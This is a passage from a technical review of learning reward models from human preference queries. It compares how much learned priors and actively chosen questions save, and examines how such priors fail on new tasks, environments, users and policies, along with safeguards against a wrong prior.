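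Hejna and Sadigh used 1.5 million labels but did not test how few would have been enough. A prior over people's preferences can be learned from far fewer. Shenfeld and colleagues learned one set of base rewards from 84 simulated users with 100 preferences each, or 8,400 in total. Training a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as many answers as their method, PReF, to reach the same performance. If that ratio holds when PReF asks 15 questions, it saves 360 answers per new user, and after 24 users the total saved exceeds the 8,400 preferences in the dataset.

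*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves a bound on a reward model's error that depends on both the number of training examples and the number of people who rated them. Its method also learns shared reward features and adapts them to a new user with a few dozen ranked pairs.

### Separating the prior from the choice of queries

An agent with a learned prior usually also chooses its queries, so comparing it with an agent that has no prior and queries at random mixes the effects of the prior and of query selection. Separating these effects requires testing agents with and without the prior, each with both chosen and random queries. Suppose an agent without a prior needs 1,000 random queries or 500 chosen ones, and an agent with a prior needs 100 random queries or 50 chosen ones. The prior then reduces the number of queries tenfold and choosing them halves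 it, whichever is added first. Comparing only the 1,000 with the 50 would show a 20-fold saving, but not how much of it came from the prior.

The four groups also show whether the two effects interact. If the agent with the prior needed 90 chosen queries instead of 50, choosing queries would help much less with a prior than without one, and if it needed only 20, choosing would help more.

Hejna and Sadigh tested three of the four combinations of prior or no prior with chosen or random queries. Their 20-fold reduction in queries relative to PEBBLE comes from the prior, because PEBBLE also chooses its queries. With the prior, choosing queries by disagreement beat random queries on some tasks, most clearly on opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. They did not test random queries without a prior. Lee and colleagues compared chosen and random queries without a prior, but on different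 tasks. Choosing helped a four-legged robot learn to walk but didn't help on two simpler tasks.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the full design. Its method, CAPE, asks how much a user wants features such as humour or formal definitions in a response, and a language model then writes the response to match. CAPE uses other people's complete preferences to learn which features tend to go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, it may ask about formal definitions next.

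CAPE was tested on simulated users, with five questions per user. A score of 0 stood for a response written with no knowledge of the user's preferences, and 100 for one written with complete knowledge. CAPE averaged between 77 and 87 on four sets of problems. Assuming that every user had average preferences, with no questions, scored between 72 and 82, so most of the benefit came from knowing what people generally want.

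Bose and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Without the learned correlations, asking more questions was hardly better than using the average preferences, because each answer revealed only one of 15 features and most users cared about just two to four. With the correlations, five chosen questions worked as well as six random ones. Even the version without correlations started with the average preferences, so none of the versions learned from scratch.

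Two other studies measured how many queries active selection saves under a learned prior. With Shenfeld and colleagues' base rewards, 15 chosen queries worked as well as more than 40 random ones. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced VPL, which infers a latent vector for each user. Choosing queries by their information gain about this vector produced equally good policies with half as many queries.

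| Study | Saving from the prior | Saving from choosing queries under the prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hejna and Sadigh | About 20-fold | Clear on some tasks, none on others |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | About 25-fold | About 2.7-fold |
| Bose and colleagues | Hardly any progress without the correlations | One question in six |

In all three studies, the prior made more difference than the choice of queries. This may not hold for other tasks, because the comparisons used only simulated users and oracles, and the earlier tasks closely resembled the new ones.

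There is less evidence on whether a prior makes selecting queries more or less useful. *RENEW* partly tests this, although it corrects world models rather than reward models. With 1,600 labels about the smallest mazes, random queries raised a pre-trained model's accuracy from 84% to 90%, while queries about the places where it was most uncertain raised it to 97%. For models trained from scratch on 10,000 labels, selected and random queries led to nearly the same errors.

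The paper suggests that a pre-trained model gives a selection rule clear targets because it is uncertain mainly where its earlier data was sparse, while an untrained model is uncertain everywhere. The paper does not test this explanation, and the different numbers of labels could also explain the result.

Oh and colleagues suggest the opposite for language models. They think choosing queries hardly helped partly because the models had already learned so much in pre-training. They did not vary the amount of pre-training, so this is also a guess. Both explanations could be right, since it is worth aiming queries at a prior's gaps when it has a few large ones, but almost any query is good enough when the prior leaves little to learn.

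### Meta-learning for individual users

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each user of a language model as a separate task. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), represents a user's reward as a weighted sum of two base rewards, much as PReF does. MRM uses MAML to find starting weights that suit a new user after one gradient step on that user's answers, and it trains the base rewards at the same time.

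Ordinary MAML gives every user equal weight, so it can neglect people with unusual tastes. MRM instead multiplies each user's loss L, measured after adaptation, by

1 / (1 + exp[−(L − t)/0.5]),

where t is the median loss in the current batch. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on the people whom the model predicts worst, without ignoring the others.

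Cai and colleagues tested MRM on two datasets. PRISM contains conversations between people and language models. After the researchers removed people with very little data, it had 1,287 users with about six conversations each. The other dataset has 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. In both, half the users supplied data for meta-training and the other half were new to the model. To adapt the model to the new users, the researchers used about three conversations from each PRISM user and 50 comparisons from each Reddit user.

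The table shows how often each method predicted a new user's preference correctly, averaged over 20 random splits of the users. The two Reddit columns differ in how many comparisons each meta-training user supplied.

| Method | How it adapts to a user | PRISM | Reddit, 100 comparisons | Reddit, 150 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model for everyone | It doesn't | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
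| PAL | Mixes a few typical users | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | Fits weights on shared base rewards | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| VPL | Infers a latent vector from past answers | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| GPO | Takes past answers as input | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Writes a description of the user | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| MRM | Adapts meta-learned weights | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
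| MRM, newer text features | Adapts meta-learned weights | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

MRM did best on both datasets, but by small margins. The last row also has an advantage unrelated to meta-learning, because it uses text features from a newer reward model than most of the competing methods used. With the older features, MRM leads the best competitor on PRISM by 0.4 percentage points and a single model for everyone by 0.7.

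When Cai and colleagues removed meta-learning and trained each user's weights separately from scratch, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%. With so few answers per person, training separately was less accurate than using one model for everyone, while starting from the meta-learned weights was slightly more accurate.

MRM's accuracy was 37.9% on the tenth of new PRISM users it predicted worst, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The method without meta-learning scored 36.1% on its own worst tenth. These low scores may be partly due to chance rather than unusual taste, since each user supplied few test questions. If the model had a 65% chance of being right on each question and every user had ten questions, the worst tenth would still average about 37%.

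Cai and colleagues did not report how many answers MRM saves at a given accuracy, so their results can't be compared directly with the 20-fold saving for robot arms. MRM predicted new users' preferences better than the competing methods at each number of examples Cai and colleagues tried, but they did not train a language model on its rewards. MRM learns from whatever comparisons a user has already made, and they leave choosing the questions to future work.

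## When does a learned prior fail on a new task?

The savings in the last section came from new tasks that closely resembled the earlier ones. A prior can cause negative transfer, where the agent does worse with the prior than without it, if the new task has a different kind of reward, an environment that responds differently, a different sort of person answering the queries, or a new policy to train on an old reward model. This happened with ordinary pre-training in Xu and colleagues' simulated houses.

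### A reward unlike the earlier ones

Enough answers will correct a prior that gives the true reward function a small but non-zero probability, but no number of answers will correct one that rules it out, perhaps because no mixture of the learned base rewards can express it. With only ten questions, this difference may not matter much.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measured the harm in bandit problems, where the agent sees a reward after every choice without having to ask. They proved that an agent using Thompson sampling with a wrong prior loses, compared with one using the right prior, at most

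2H² · d · B.

H is the number of rounds, B is the largest possible gap between the best and worst options, and d is the distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. For some specially constructed priors, the loss does grow with H².

The agent can't lose more than HB in total, so the bound is informative only when d is below 1/(2H), or 0.05 for ten rounds. In the two-route example, the rewards of B and C have the same sign about 80% of the time if their correlation is 0.8, and 50% of the time if they are unrelated, so those two priors are at least 0.3 apart. The bound is therefore useful when the agent's prior is slightly off, but not when the prior relies on a correlation that has disappeared.

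Correlations are also the hardest part of a Gaussian prior to learn. The number of earlier tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues need for their guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of options, or with the square if the agent already knows the variances and correlations. In a simulation with six options and ten rounds, an agent that had estimated the means and correlations from 5,000 earlier tasks did nearly as well as one that knew the true prior. When an agent had estimated only the means, its performance levelled off much lower.

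### An environment that responds differently

A learned reward function can contain errors that have no effect until the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X half the time and outcome Y the other half. X is worth 10 and Y is worth 0, so the action is worth 5 on average. A reward model that swaps these values also gives the action an average value of 5 and produces the same behaviour. In a new environment, the action leads to X 90% of the time and is worth 9 on average. The model gives it a value of 1, so the agent chooses a safe alternative worth 4.

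Skalse and colleagues proved that such errors can be arbitrarily large. A reward function can match the true reward's average for every action in the old environment, yet give any chosen values in the new environment to the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. No amount of expert demonstration data can distinguish this function from the true reward. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the state and action.

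A learned prior can also fail when the discount factor changes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the standard models of expert behaviour cannot guarantee the right policy if the dynamics or the discount factor changes. Changing only the starting states does no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for new dynamics.

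Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Suppose a person can compare any two clips, including single steps, and makes errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Unlimited answers then determine the reward of every transition possible in the training environment. Comparing a clip that ends in X with one that ends in Y would fix the mistake above. But no clip can show a transition that was impossible in training, such as walking through a doorway that exists only in the new house.

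A learned prior can also fail when episode length varies in the new task, because queries usually compare clips of equal length. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons identify only differences in reward. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 5, but the learned reward is too high by 2 at every step. If every episode lasts ten steps, the error changes no rankings. Now suppose the new environment ends the episode at the goal. Going straight there in three steps has a true return of 2, and wandering for ten steps has a true return of −10. Under the learned reward, the returns are 8 and 10, so the agent wanders.

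Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. In the example with X and Y, the first environment gives only the equation 0.5x + 0.5y = 5. A second environment, where X occurs 90% of the time, adds 0.9x + 0.1y = 9. Solving the two equations gives x = 10 and y = 0.

These theorems show what can go wrong but don't estimate how often it does. ANOLE's tests avoided the problem by keeping the environment fixed. Ellis and colleagues came closer to testing it by asking queries about one robot arm and applying the learned reward to another, but they did not train policies on that reward.

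### A person unlike those in training

The clearest results on new users come from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), which tested several personalised reward models on PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users. PReF, which fits each person's weights on shared base rewards, predicted preferences well for its training users but much less well for new users. The table shows the percentage of preferences predicted correctly.

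| Users' tastes | One model for everyone, new users | PReF, training users | PReF, new users | VRF, new users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very diverse | 90.5% | 94.4% | 81.1% | 95.1% |
| Moderately diverse | 91.0% | 94.0% | 82.4% | 94.7% |
| Nearly uniform | 94.6% | 94.3% | 90.4% | 96.4% |

In all three rows, new users would have been better off with a model that ignored their individual tastes. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how PReF fits each new person's weights, which is from that person's few answers alone, without information about which weights are common.

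Their remedy, VRF, represents each person as a Gaussian in a space of preferences, with a wider spread for people who have given few or inconsistent answers. It weights each base reward by how close its own learned Gaussian is to the person's. VRF also makes less confident predictions when the relevant base rewards disagree:

P(first response preferred) = s(m / √(1 + πv/8)),

where s is the logistic curve, and m and v are the weighted mean and variance of the differences that the base rewards predict. With m = 2, the prediction is 88% if the base rewards agree completely and 73% if v is 8.

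On real people's preferences, VRF's lead over a single shared model shrank to one or two percentage points, but its confidence was more accurate. On the PRISM conversations, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.7 percentage points with VRF and 8.4 with the shared model. The new users in these tests came from the same pool as the training users, so people from a different population could be even harder to predict.

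General reward models also have trouble with individual tastes. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, was below 76% accuracy in all three domains. A larger model was not always better, as one family's 20-billion-parameter model did worse than its 7-billion-parameter model in every domain.

Giving unusual users more weight in training helps only a little. Cai and colleagues gave extra weight to poorly predicted users, which raised accuracy on the worst-predicted tenth of new users by 0.7 percentage points. Focusing on the hardest tenth of each training batch helped those users less than focusing on the hardest half.

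A new person may also want the same things as earlier people but answer less reliably. Suppose the agent has learned that people are right 95% of the time, and the new person is right 70% of the time. After two answers in favour of the same option, the agent is 99.7% sure that the person prefers it, when it should be 84% sure, so it may stop asking too soon. It can reduce this risk by estimating each person's reliability along with their reward, much as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf estimated each demonstrator's skill.

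### A new policy trained on an old reward model

Even when the task, environment and person stay the same, a reward model may fail to train a second policy. During reward learning, the agent asks about behaviour that its current policy produces, so the reward model is accurate mainly for that behaviour. A new policy starts out behaving differently, so the model may score its behaviour inaccurately.

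In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing each learned reward model and training new policies on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, they had an oracle compare a fixed 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of clips and varied how long the original policy trained, from one million to eight million steps. They repeated each setting ten times and trained five new policies on each reward model.

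Longer training gave the original policy higher true returns but gave the new policies lower ones. With eight million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while one million steps produced a mix of good and bad. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward models from the longer runs therefore never learned to guide a new policy from poor running to good. Reward learning is usually graded by the return of the policy trained alongside the reward model, which would have favoured the worse reward models here.

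A second test used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely entered the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes predicted very high rewards there. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the originals and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Every new policy did at least as well as the original when the predictions of five reward models were averaged.

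Suppose one model's predictions for 200 unfamiliar squares have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The largest overestimate will typically be about 14, which is more than the best real reward of 10. Averaging the predictions of five models with independent errors lowers it to about 6. Real networks often make the same mistakes, so averaging may help less in practice.

These tests were small and used simple rewards, and longer training did not harm the new policies in a different grid. But Shang and colleagues' 2026 result supports the general concern, because it implies that the same error in a reward model can help one starting policy and harm another. A more cautious remedy than averaging is to optimise for the reward models in which the policy does worst, as Mohammedalamen and Bowling did with their plant-watering robot. Another is to keep asking questions while the new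 policy trains, as Eberhard and colleagues did with molecules.

### How choosing questions can make a wrong prior worse

An agent that chooses its questions uses the prior both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer. In the two-route example with a learned correlation of 0.8 between B and C, the robot values an exact answer about C at 0.26 and goes right if C's reward is above 1.875, which happens 27% of the time.

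If B and C are unrelated in the new task, the robot learns nothing about B from a high value for C. Each time it switches, its expected reward falls from 1 on the left route to 0 on the right. If the correlation is reversed, it switches exactly when B is likely to be bad. The table shows the average change in return compared with not asking, before subtracting the penalty for asking. The cautious robot assigns equal probability to correlations of 0.8 and zero, so it switches only when C's reward is above 3.75.

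| True correlation | Robot that trusts the prior | Cautious robot, if it asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| 0 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| −0.8 | −0.79 | −0.40 |

The trusting robot breaks even at a true correlation of about 0.41, so a prior that gets the direction of a relationship right can still do harm if it overstates the strength.

The wrong prior also makes the robot less likely to ask the question that would reveal the error. Suppose a question about C costs 0.1, while one about A or B costs 0.3. The robot asks about C first and learns that its reward is 3. It now believes that B has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 1.44, and it values an exact answer about B at 0.24. This is less than the 0.3 the question costs, so the robot stops asking and goes right. If B and C are in fact unrelated, B still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the answer would be worth 1.40. C's reward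 did not look unusual, so the robot had no reason to doubt the correlation.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, studied a related problem, in which the learner's model cannot represent the truth. In one of their tests, the truth is the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², but the learner assumes a straight line. Answers at the two ends of the range, x = −4 and x = 4, are the most informative about a line. If the learner collects many answers there, it settles on the line y = 2x − 7, which has a mean squared error of about 34 over the whole range. Evenly spread questions would lead to a line with an error of about 5.7. More answers at the ends would only make the learner more confident in the worse line.

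They proposed multiplying a question's information gain by

1 − λ · (D_after / D_before),

where D measures how much the questions asked so far differ from the situations where the learner will use its predictions. This favours questions that make the whole set more representative. With ten questions, the new rule had a lower error than either pure information gain or random questions. In a harder version with a cubic curve, rules that gave information gain much more weight than representativeness did worse than random questions. When the learner's model was correct, all the methods ended with similar errors.

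Representativeness is only part of the explanation. Tang and colleagues' best rule also favours questions where the current model disagrees with a second model, trained to fit the same answers differently. This rule had the lowest error in all three of their tests with a wrong model, even though its questions were the least representative in two of those tests. None of the tests involved learning rewards.

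### Safeguards

**Broader priors.** The simplest protection is to assume that a pattern from earlier tasks might not hold. At a query cost of 0.1, the cautious robot in the table wouldn't ask about C, because it values the answer at only 0.04. It would ask about B, which is worth 0.40 whatever the correlation. However, a cautious robot gains less from the prior when the correlation does hold.

Assuming noisier answers has a similar effect. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) found that models that assume more variable observations are less affected by the bias from active selection. If the trusting robot assumed that answers about C had a noise variance of 9, it would change its estimate of B by half as much and switch routes as rarely as the cautious robot.

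Some questions should be chosen at random, so that they don't depend on the prior. In the two-route example, a random question might be about B even when the prior leaves little uncertainty about it. A small budget allows only a few such questions, though Hejna and Sadigh chose half of theirs at random in the Meta-World tasks with people, for a different reason.

**Checks against early answers.** The agent can record the prior's prediction before each answer and count how many predictions are correct. If a good prior correctly predicts 80% of answers to random questions and a useless one 50%, an agent that discards any prior with six or fewer correct predictions out of ten will discard a useless prior 83% of the time and a good one 12% of the time. But ten questions was the whole query budget in the tests of POEM and ANOLE.

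Counting how many answers the prior predicts correctly is a poor test when the agent chooses its questions actively. If it asks about pairs that it expects to be close to 50–50, even an excellent prior will predict only about half the answers. A better check compares how probable the answers were under the learned prior and under an alternative. After learning that C's reward is 3, the trusting robot expects B's to be around 1.6. If it asks about B and finds that the reward is −2, that answer is about 33 times as probable with no correlation as with a correlation of 0.8. One well-chosen question can therefore expose a bad prior, provided the agent asks it.

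**Falling back to scratch.** The agent can maintain two beliefs, one starting from the learned prior and the other from a vague one, and shift weight towards whichever predicts the answers better, rather than decide once whether to keep the learned prior. If the vague belief starts with a weight of 10%, the combined probability of any set of answers is at least a tenth of what the vague belief alone would give. The agent's predictions can therefore be worse than those of learning from scratch by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits in total, however many questions it asks, which is less information than four error-free yes-or-no answers could supply.

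This guarantee covers predictions for the questions the agent asks. It doesn't cover the better questions an agent without the learned prior might have asked, or the reward lost by acting before the weights have shifted. IMBUE's filter is a similar safeguard, but it applies to each earlier respondent's data instead of the whole prior.
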